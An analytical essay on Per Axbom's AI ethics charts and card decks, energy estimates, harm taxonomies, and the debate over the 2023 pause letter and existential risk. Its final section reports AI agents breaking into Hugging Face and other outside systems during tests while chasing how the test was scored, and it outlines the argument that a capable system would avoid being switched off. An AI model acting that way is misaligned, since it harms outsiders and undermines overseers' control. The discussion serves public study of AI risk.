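People kept telling Axbom that AI is just a tool, no different from a hammer. That same June he answered with a poster, *If a Hammer Was Like AI* (Axbom, 2023). The hammer in the poster mostly hits the thumbs of Black, Brown and underserved people, and users can subscribe to it but never own it. It is also good for building elaborate structures that don't stand up to scrutiny, which is his analogy for misinformation. The poster's nine labels cover 11 of the chart's 18 elements. Axbom later said he had made it quickly, out of frustration, without thinking very deeply about the ethical problems of real hammers.

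Axbom doesn't object to calling AI a tool, only to calling it "just a tool". He says the word "just" is there to shed accountability, because it suggests that all tools are ethically alike. He compares AI to a touchless soap dispenser that doesn't react to dark skin. Nobody can fix that by learning to use the dispenser better, so the fault is the manufacturer's.

The example is convincing, but someone who says that AI is just a tool may mean that it has no mind and that people must answer for what it does, which Axbom also argued in his essays. He would disagree only if the speaker held the users responsible and left out the makers.

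On the poster, Axbom also puts the hammer's energy use at about 100 times that of other tools for a similar result. He calls this number intentionally provocative, since OpenAI and other companies did not disclose their energy use. By some estimates, one ChatGPT query used ten times as much energy as a Google search. Axbom assumed that a person needs ten prompts to get the desired response, which brings the total to 100 times.

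Companies have published figures since then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for two minutes. In August 2025, Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours. The usual figure for a search is 0.3 watt-hours, which Google gave in 2009. One prompt therefore uses between 0.8 and 1.1 times as much energy as a search, and ten prompts use about 8 to 11 times as much. On these figures, the poster's figure is about ten times too high.

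The result depends on that old figure for searches. If a search now takes a tenth of the energy it took in 2009, the result is back to about 100. The result also applies only to short text exchanges. The research group Epoch AI estimated in February 2025 that a typical ChatGPT question used about 0.3 watt-hours, but that one with a very long document attached, about 100,000 word fragments, could use almost 40 watt-hours, as much as 130 searches.

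Neither sum includes training, and a low figure per prompt can still add up to a large total. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres of all kinds used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030. Axbom also asks the more basic question of whether a task needs AI at all. He suggests writing a wedding speech with pen and paper, which will use less energy than AI however efficient data centres become.

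### The card decks

On 1 March 2026, Axbom launched a free website that presents his elements as playing cards. It opened with two decks, one for his first chart, from 2021, and one called *13 Principles for Good Technology*. Axbom (2025) had drawn up the principles the previous May for teaching and workshops, inspired by the writer Wendell Berry's 1987 essay on why he would not buy a computer. One principle is that new technology should use less energy than whatever it replaces. The hammer fails that test whether it uses 10 or 100 times as much energy.

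The site, *Axbom's Playing Cards*, now has two more decks of 18 cards each. "Elements of AI Ethics" keeps the six sections of the 2023 chart. "Harms of the AI ecosystem", which comes from an infographic on Axbom's own website, has four categories: what it takes to build AI, who controls it, what happens when organisations use it on people, and what is left behind. This order follows AI from its raw materials to its waste, so a group can ask at each stage who is harmed to make the next one possible. Axbom's November 2023 diagram, *Explaining responsibility, impact and power in AI*, similarly showed who finances AI systems, who contributes to them and who benefits or suffers.

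AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the large technology companies, also called for attention to the whole industry, and complained of a misplaced focus on whether a single system is good or bad. It observed that the market had looked open to newcomers in 2023, but that the main companies two years later were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. That supports Axbom's element on power concentration, at least within the United States, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 that anyone could download.

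The cards add questions to the charts' descriptions. Those in Axbom's *Elements of Digital Ethics* deck show how this works. Suppose a public agency that pays housing allowance wants a chatbot to answer questions about who qualifies. Its staff draw four cards from different sections:

- **Technosolutionism** asks what the agency is turning into code that it could eliminate instead. The staff look through their calls and find that many concern one confusing letter. Rewriting the letter would help more people than the chatbot, and sooner.
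- **Invisible decision-making** asks who needs to know how the code works. The chatbot is only supposed to explain the rules. But a woman who reads that she probably doesn't qualify may never apply, so she gets no formal decision and has nothing to appeal against. The agency would not even know that it had turned her away.
- **Monoculture** asks whose perspectives the work needs, and when. Applicants who speak little Swedish are likely to get the worst answers, so they should try the chatbot before the agency buys it.
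- **Worker exploitation** (called worker endangerment until Axbom renamed it for the cards) asks what the agency requires of its suppliers. It could ask bidders who labelled their training data and on what terms. It has to do so before it signs, because afterwards it has little leverage.

The most useful card here may be technosolutionism, which Axbom left off the AI chart. That is a good reason to use both decks.

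The agency needs the four questions from Axbom's handbook to decide which problem to deal with first. In his workshop slides, *Digital Ethics as a Driver of Design Innovation* (2023), he pairs these questions with the elements. By those questions, the woman who never applies should come first, because she could lose her home, the agency's own chatbot would have misled her, and people who need housing allowance have little money to fall back on.

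### The chart as a catalog

The AI chart mixes harms with their causes, as the 2021 chart did, and sometimes groups different causes together. Its element on misinformation covers both troll farms that produce lies and a lawyer who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Better filters might hinder the troll farm, but the lawyer needed to check his references. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would separate the two cases because it divides intentional harm, such as misuse, from unintentional harm, such as failures of human oversight. Hilde Weerts's *List of Harms* has separate columns for hazards and harms, so inadequate testing is listed as the hazard and the resulting injury as the harm. Either would be more useful than the chart to a team choosing a remedy.

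As with the 2021 chart, the mixture matters little in a discussion. But Axbom claims more for this chart than he did for the first. He says it can help people prioritise, although it too gives no likelihood or severity. He also labels the harms on it as "real harm that is actually happening" and calls four of the 18 elements "acceleration". Both are claims of fact, and "acceleration" is a claim about how fast something is growing.

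Axbom supports the harms in his chart mostly with press reports from 2023, which can show that a harm exists but not how common it is. In one, Jennifer DeStefano got a call that seemed to come from her sobbing, kidnapped daughter, who was in fact safe. CNN reported only that DeStefano believed scammers had cloned her daughter's voice. Axbom also cites Cyberhaven's finding that 11% of what employees paste into ChatGPT is confidential. Cyberhaven sells software to prevent such leaks. He identified a real trend from one early example of court cases invented by AI. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 examples.

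A severity scale could still miss some harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. It rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as monoculture and values detachment, which are both on Axbom's chart. European law has a similar weakness, according to *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium. EU rules mainly address technical risk, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals, and largely miss collective risks.

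For coverage, the best comparison is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which by 2025 had collected more than 1,600 risks from 65 earlier frameworks. It sorts them into seven domains:

| MIT domain | Closest elements on Axbom's AI chart |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Acceleration of bias and prejudice; acceleration of injustice |
| Privacy and security | Data and privacy breaches; nothing on attacks against AI systems |
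| Misinformation | Acceleration of misinformation |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Acceleration of fraud and deepfakes; nothing on cyberattacks or weapons |
| Human-computer interaction | Deception by design; values detachment; instigation of self-harm |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power concentration; carbon costs; regulatory avoidance; nothing on lost jobs |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Invisible decision-making; little else |

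The omission of jobs is surprising, because one of the headlines Axbom cites is about an eating disorder helpline that fired its human staff and then had to disable the chatbot Tessa for harmful answers. He uses it as an example of deception by design and doesn't mention the staff again. The gap on security has become more serious. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would fit only awkwardly under data breaches. Axbom deliberately covers little of system safety because he considers much of that domain a distraction.

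Axbom's reading of the news served him well on fraud, which he gave its own element in 2023. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) extracted about 3,000 risks from nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and compared them with MIT's repository and a database of real incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems and researchers about broad social effects. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the incidents.

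The repository is also too big to go through in a meeting. Because the number of AI risks was overwhelming, a contributor to the software testers' community Ministry of Testing had Claude research and structure MIT's material on discrimination and toxicity, and published the result in August 2026 as an *AI Risk Deck*. A team could reasonably begin with Axbom's single page, then go to the repository for what he leaves out, starting with jobs and security.

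## The dispute over existential risk, from the 2023 pause letter to 2026

Axbom kept most of system safety off his AI chart because he thinks talk of machines escaping human control distracts from harm that is already happening. He first argued this at length in response to an open letter.

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

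In *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic*, Axbom asks whether a call to pause is a good thing and answers, "Well, yes – but no." He was already attacking the hype around AI and admits that on the surface he ought to applaud the letter, but he disliked who stood behind it and what they had left out. He doesn't oppose the technology itself. In a 2022 talk, part of which he reposted in August 2023, he said "I believe in AI" and urged people to reconsider how they define progress and who gets a share of it (Axbom, 2023).

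### The charges and the letter's text

His most serious charge is that the letter contains "essentially no mention" of current harm. Axbom says it should have covered leaks of personal data, biased output, exploited workers in Kenya, energy use and the many languages that the tools barely cover, among other harms. He overstates this a little. The Future of Life Institute's letter did ask whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs. It also called for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic material and liability for harm caused by AI. Axbom had complained that same month about companies escaping liability. But the letter treated propaganda and job losses as future choices, and left out bias, the exploited workers and the climate.

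The Future of Life Institute answered critics on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which names discrimination, misinformation, effects on labour and environmental damage as harms that deserve work now. It also mentions the institute's support for the European AI liability directive, which the Commission later withdrew. The institute therefore cared more about present harm than Axbom acknowledged, though readers could not have learned that from the letter.

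Axbom's list of current AI harms includes help for people who want to make malware or invent chemical weapons, which doesn't fit his argument. He links to a report that AI had suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. The Future of Life Institute cites the same research as a reason to worry about more powerful systems. Nobody had made or used any of those weapons, so Axbom was willing to count a possible catastrophe as a present harm when it came from human misuse. His disagreement with the institute is therefore narrower than a choice between present and future harms. The chart he published in June doesn't include malware or weapons.

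He is right about the citation. The letter's first sentence is about the risks of AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", and the first work in its footnote is *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on language models. Axbom quotes one of its authors, Timnit Gebru, who objected that the paper identifies claims of human-competitive intelligence as one of the biggest harms of such models. The paper is listed first only because the footnote's twelve works are in alphabetical order. It does describe serious risks to society, but from systems its authors consider nothing like human intelligence.

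Axbom also calls six months a red herring, since anyone who has worked in IT knows how little changes in that time. The institute agreed that its proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would let competing companies stop and coordinate. That reasonably explains the purpose of a pause, but the length still seems arbitrary. Axbom also asked who would check whether a laboratory was secretly training something larger. The institute proposed a threshold based on the amount of computation in a training run, which an inspector could measure, but the threshold doesn't settle who would do the inspecting.

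The institute's reply confirms his suspicion that people harmed by AI, such as someone a biased program had turned down for a flat, were excluded. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The safety rules were to come from "AI labs and independent experts".

Axbom also suspects ethicswashing, since powerful people could sign the letter, do nothing more, and later cite it as proof that they had tried. This suspicion seems fair for at least one signatory, Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared and announced it in July. But most of the professors who signed had no AI product to answer for, so it is hard to see why they would have wanted such proof. Axbom's explanation that the billionaires fear AI because they want to be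 its masters has very little support. His textual evidence is the word "loyal", which comes last in the letter's list of eight qualities that AI systems should have, after "accurate" and "safe".

### Longtermism

Axbom places the institute in a network of billionaire-funded groups that promote longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Axbom says representatives of longtermism have put future lives before current ones, valued lives in rich countries above lives in poor ones, and played down climate change because it won't kill everybody.

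Each charge has a source, but none describes the whole movement. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue, in a paper on "strong longtermism", that effects on the far future should decide our most important choices. In his popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill claims only that the long term is one key priority among others. The remark about rich countries comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, in which he reasoned that saving a life in a rich country does more for innovation and economic growth, other things being equal. The conclusion is ugly, and Axbom can fairly hold it against the reasoning behind it. But it doesn't describe how effective altruists spend their money, much of which goes to preventing malaria and other diseases in poor countries. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord rates climate change far below AI as a threat to humanity's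 survival over the next century, at roughly one chance in a thousand against one in ten for AI. But MacAskill treats clean energy as a standard by which to judge other longtermist projects.

A person can also worry about extinction without being a longtermist. If a measure lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in a thousand, it would save about eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. It is hard to know whether a measure does that, and no moral theory will help. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg who signed the letter, has used longtermist arguments and still thinks they are valid. But in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he calls them "unnecessarily roundabout" for public debate, since the danger he has in mind could kill his readers and their families within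 years.

### "It will kill us all!"

At the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Days later Axbom released his AI chart, announcing it as an answer to what Axbom called a "misleading narrative of doom". In the essay he had mainly criticised one letter. In the chart, Axbom made a more general claim. He labelled "It will kill us all!" as imagined because he thinks there is "no evidence" for it, and he considers it harmful to spread the idea. Under the element "fearmongering sentience claims", he gives four effects of such talk:

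- It pulls attention away from harms that are happening.
- It makes people trust the output of AI systems more, because they think of the systems as all-powerful beings.
- It shifts accountability from the makers to the machines.
- It gives power to those who warn, who seem to be the only people able to save us and can therefore tell lawmakers how to regulate.

The element's name joins two ideas, that AI has feelings and that AI might take over. Axbom had done the same in his essay, where he accused the letter of promoting the idea of sentience. The letter never uses the words "sentience" or "consciousness", but it does refer to "digital minds" and "nonhuman minds", which a reader could easily take to mean minds that feel.

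The usual argument for existential risk doesn't assume that AI has feelings. Häggström sets it out in two parts. The first is that people can build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world, and may do so fairly soon. The second is that, unless its makers take great care, such a machine may pursue something other than human welfare. Häggström supports the second part with two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. One is that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a very clever system may not have kind aims. The other is that some intermediate steps help with nearly every goal. For example, a system that has been switched off can't finish any task, so a capable system has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death.

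Häggström admits that this isn't a mathematical proof. The theses describe an agent that consistently plans for a goal, and critics can reasonably doubt whether a program trained to predict text and please its users will ever be like that. They can also doubt that the first part of the argument will come true soon, although that has become harder. But Axbom's observation that software has no feelings, even if correct, answers neither part.

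His claim that the biggest names in the industry fuel the fear is true but incomplete. Häggström agrees that the heads of the leading laboratories sign warnings while racing ahead. But by the institute's count, the letter's signatories at the end of March included more than 1,500 professors as well as more than 1,800 chief executives, and Häggström himself has no AI company to promote. A commercial motive would be a reason to check a warning carefully, but it would not show that the warning is false.

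A more modest version of Axbom's position would avoid most of these objections. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but puts present harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. This judgement about priorities doesn't depend on calling the danger imaginary.

### Do the warnings distract people?

Distraction has received the most attention of the four effects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call it the Distraction Argument and list it as one of three common arguments against concern about existential risk. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) The danger could be real even if warnings about it distract people, so the argument can show at most that people should talk about the danger less.

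Häggström, who was answering AI ethicists in general and doesn't mention Axbom, questions whether attention works this way. Alarm about extinction might make people more interested in AI as a whole, and some of that interest could go to bias, whereas a fixed amount of public attention for AI would mean that time spent on extinction was taken from bias. He cites two preliminary studies that point to such a gain. He would like AI ethics and AI safety to become allies against people who want to build AI as fast as possible, since both fields want companies to be able to control what they make. Axbom's entry on invisible decision-making is about owners who have lost that ability.

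The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and 1,500 of them British. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, another saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

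The catastrophe headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. For each question, the table gives the change compared with the control group, first in the earlier study that used the question and then in the third study.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
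|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests, and it is evidence against Axbom's view. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not recur. In every group of the third study, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

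This is good evidence that reading about existential risk from AI doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. Hoes is more cautious than the article's title, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The participants had read a few headlines and could give every danger a high score in these ratings, whereas parliaments have limited time for AI and newspapers have limited space. A survey of the public can't show whether long-term risks distract those institutions from present ones.

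Other research gives Axbom a tactical reason to emphasize nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Perhaps the warnings distract so little from these nearer harms because they don't move most people much.

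The experiments do not test Axbom's other three effects. In one study Hoes and Gilardi asked how powerful people think AI is, but their main text gives no result for that question, and a person can think a system is powerful without trusting its answers. Fear could just as well make people trust it less. On accountability, warnings may hurt the companies. A firm that has said publicly that its systems could escape control will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen such an escape. The idea that warnings bring power is more plausible. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs such risks, notes that AI's existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That month Axbom published a diagram in which the owners and financial backers of AI claim to know best how to handle it, and court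 lawmakers.

### What happened in 2026

Human extinction by AI can have no precedent, so evidence has to concern the steps that might lead to it. In 2023 there was little such evidence. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, but that is opinion. As late as November 2025, El Louadi could still question every link in the chain from self-improving AI to human extinction in *Humanity in the Age of AI*.

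In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their abilities. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents took part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

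After these incidents, "no evidence" is no longer a tenable reply to people who worry about losing control of AI. Capable systems acted in ways their makers had not intended, and this affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The Hugging Face case resembles what Häggström's second thesis describes, since the agents sought information that would help with their task, and whether they felt anything made no difference. The case also weakens an inference Axbom made when he launched the chart. He wrote that all the harms are human-made "and hence are under human control", but people can fail to control what they make.

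None of this shows that extinction is likely. People discovered the intrusions, investigated them and published their findings. To threaten humanity, a system would have to do far more than break into computers, and keep going against determined opposition. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, a paper on free will in people and machines, holds that human failure should be the default explanation when AI systems misbehave. It cites an encouraging result in which the ordinary safeguards of real use cut a model's harmful behaviour more than a hundredfold. But the people who fear losing control of AI also expect that to happen through human failure, so human failure and loss of control are compatible explanations.

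The incidents also support what Axbom had said about responsibility. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The state blames OpenAI for allowing the break-in, whatever the company's agents were trying to do. No court has ruled on that claim yet.

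Axbom doesn't seem to have published anything about extinction risk between 2024 and 2026, so his view of these events is unknown, but we can compare his suspicion of 2023 with what the industry did next. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with the backing of Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets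 to shape the rules meant to restrain it.

This is close to the fourth effect on Axbom's list. The people giving the warnings are telling lawmakers how to regulate, and a large company can afford compulsory assessments more easily than a new competitor can. But a government that can stop a company's training runs has real power over it, and the employees who signed in July were asking for limits on their own work. Demands to slow down also come from outside the industry, including *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026).

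Amodei also delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which suggests Axbom was right to doubt what a short pause achieves. Amodei's proposals target the most advanced models, so they would do little for a job applicant whom an ordinary, biased program rejects today.
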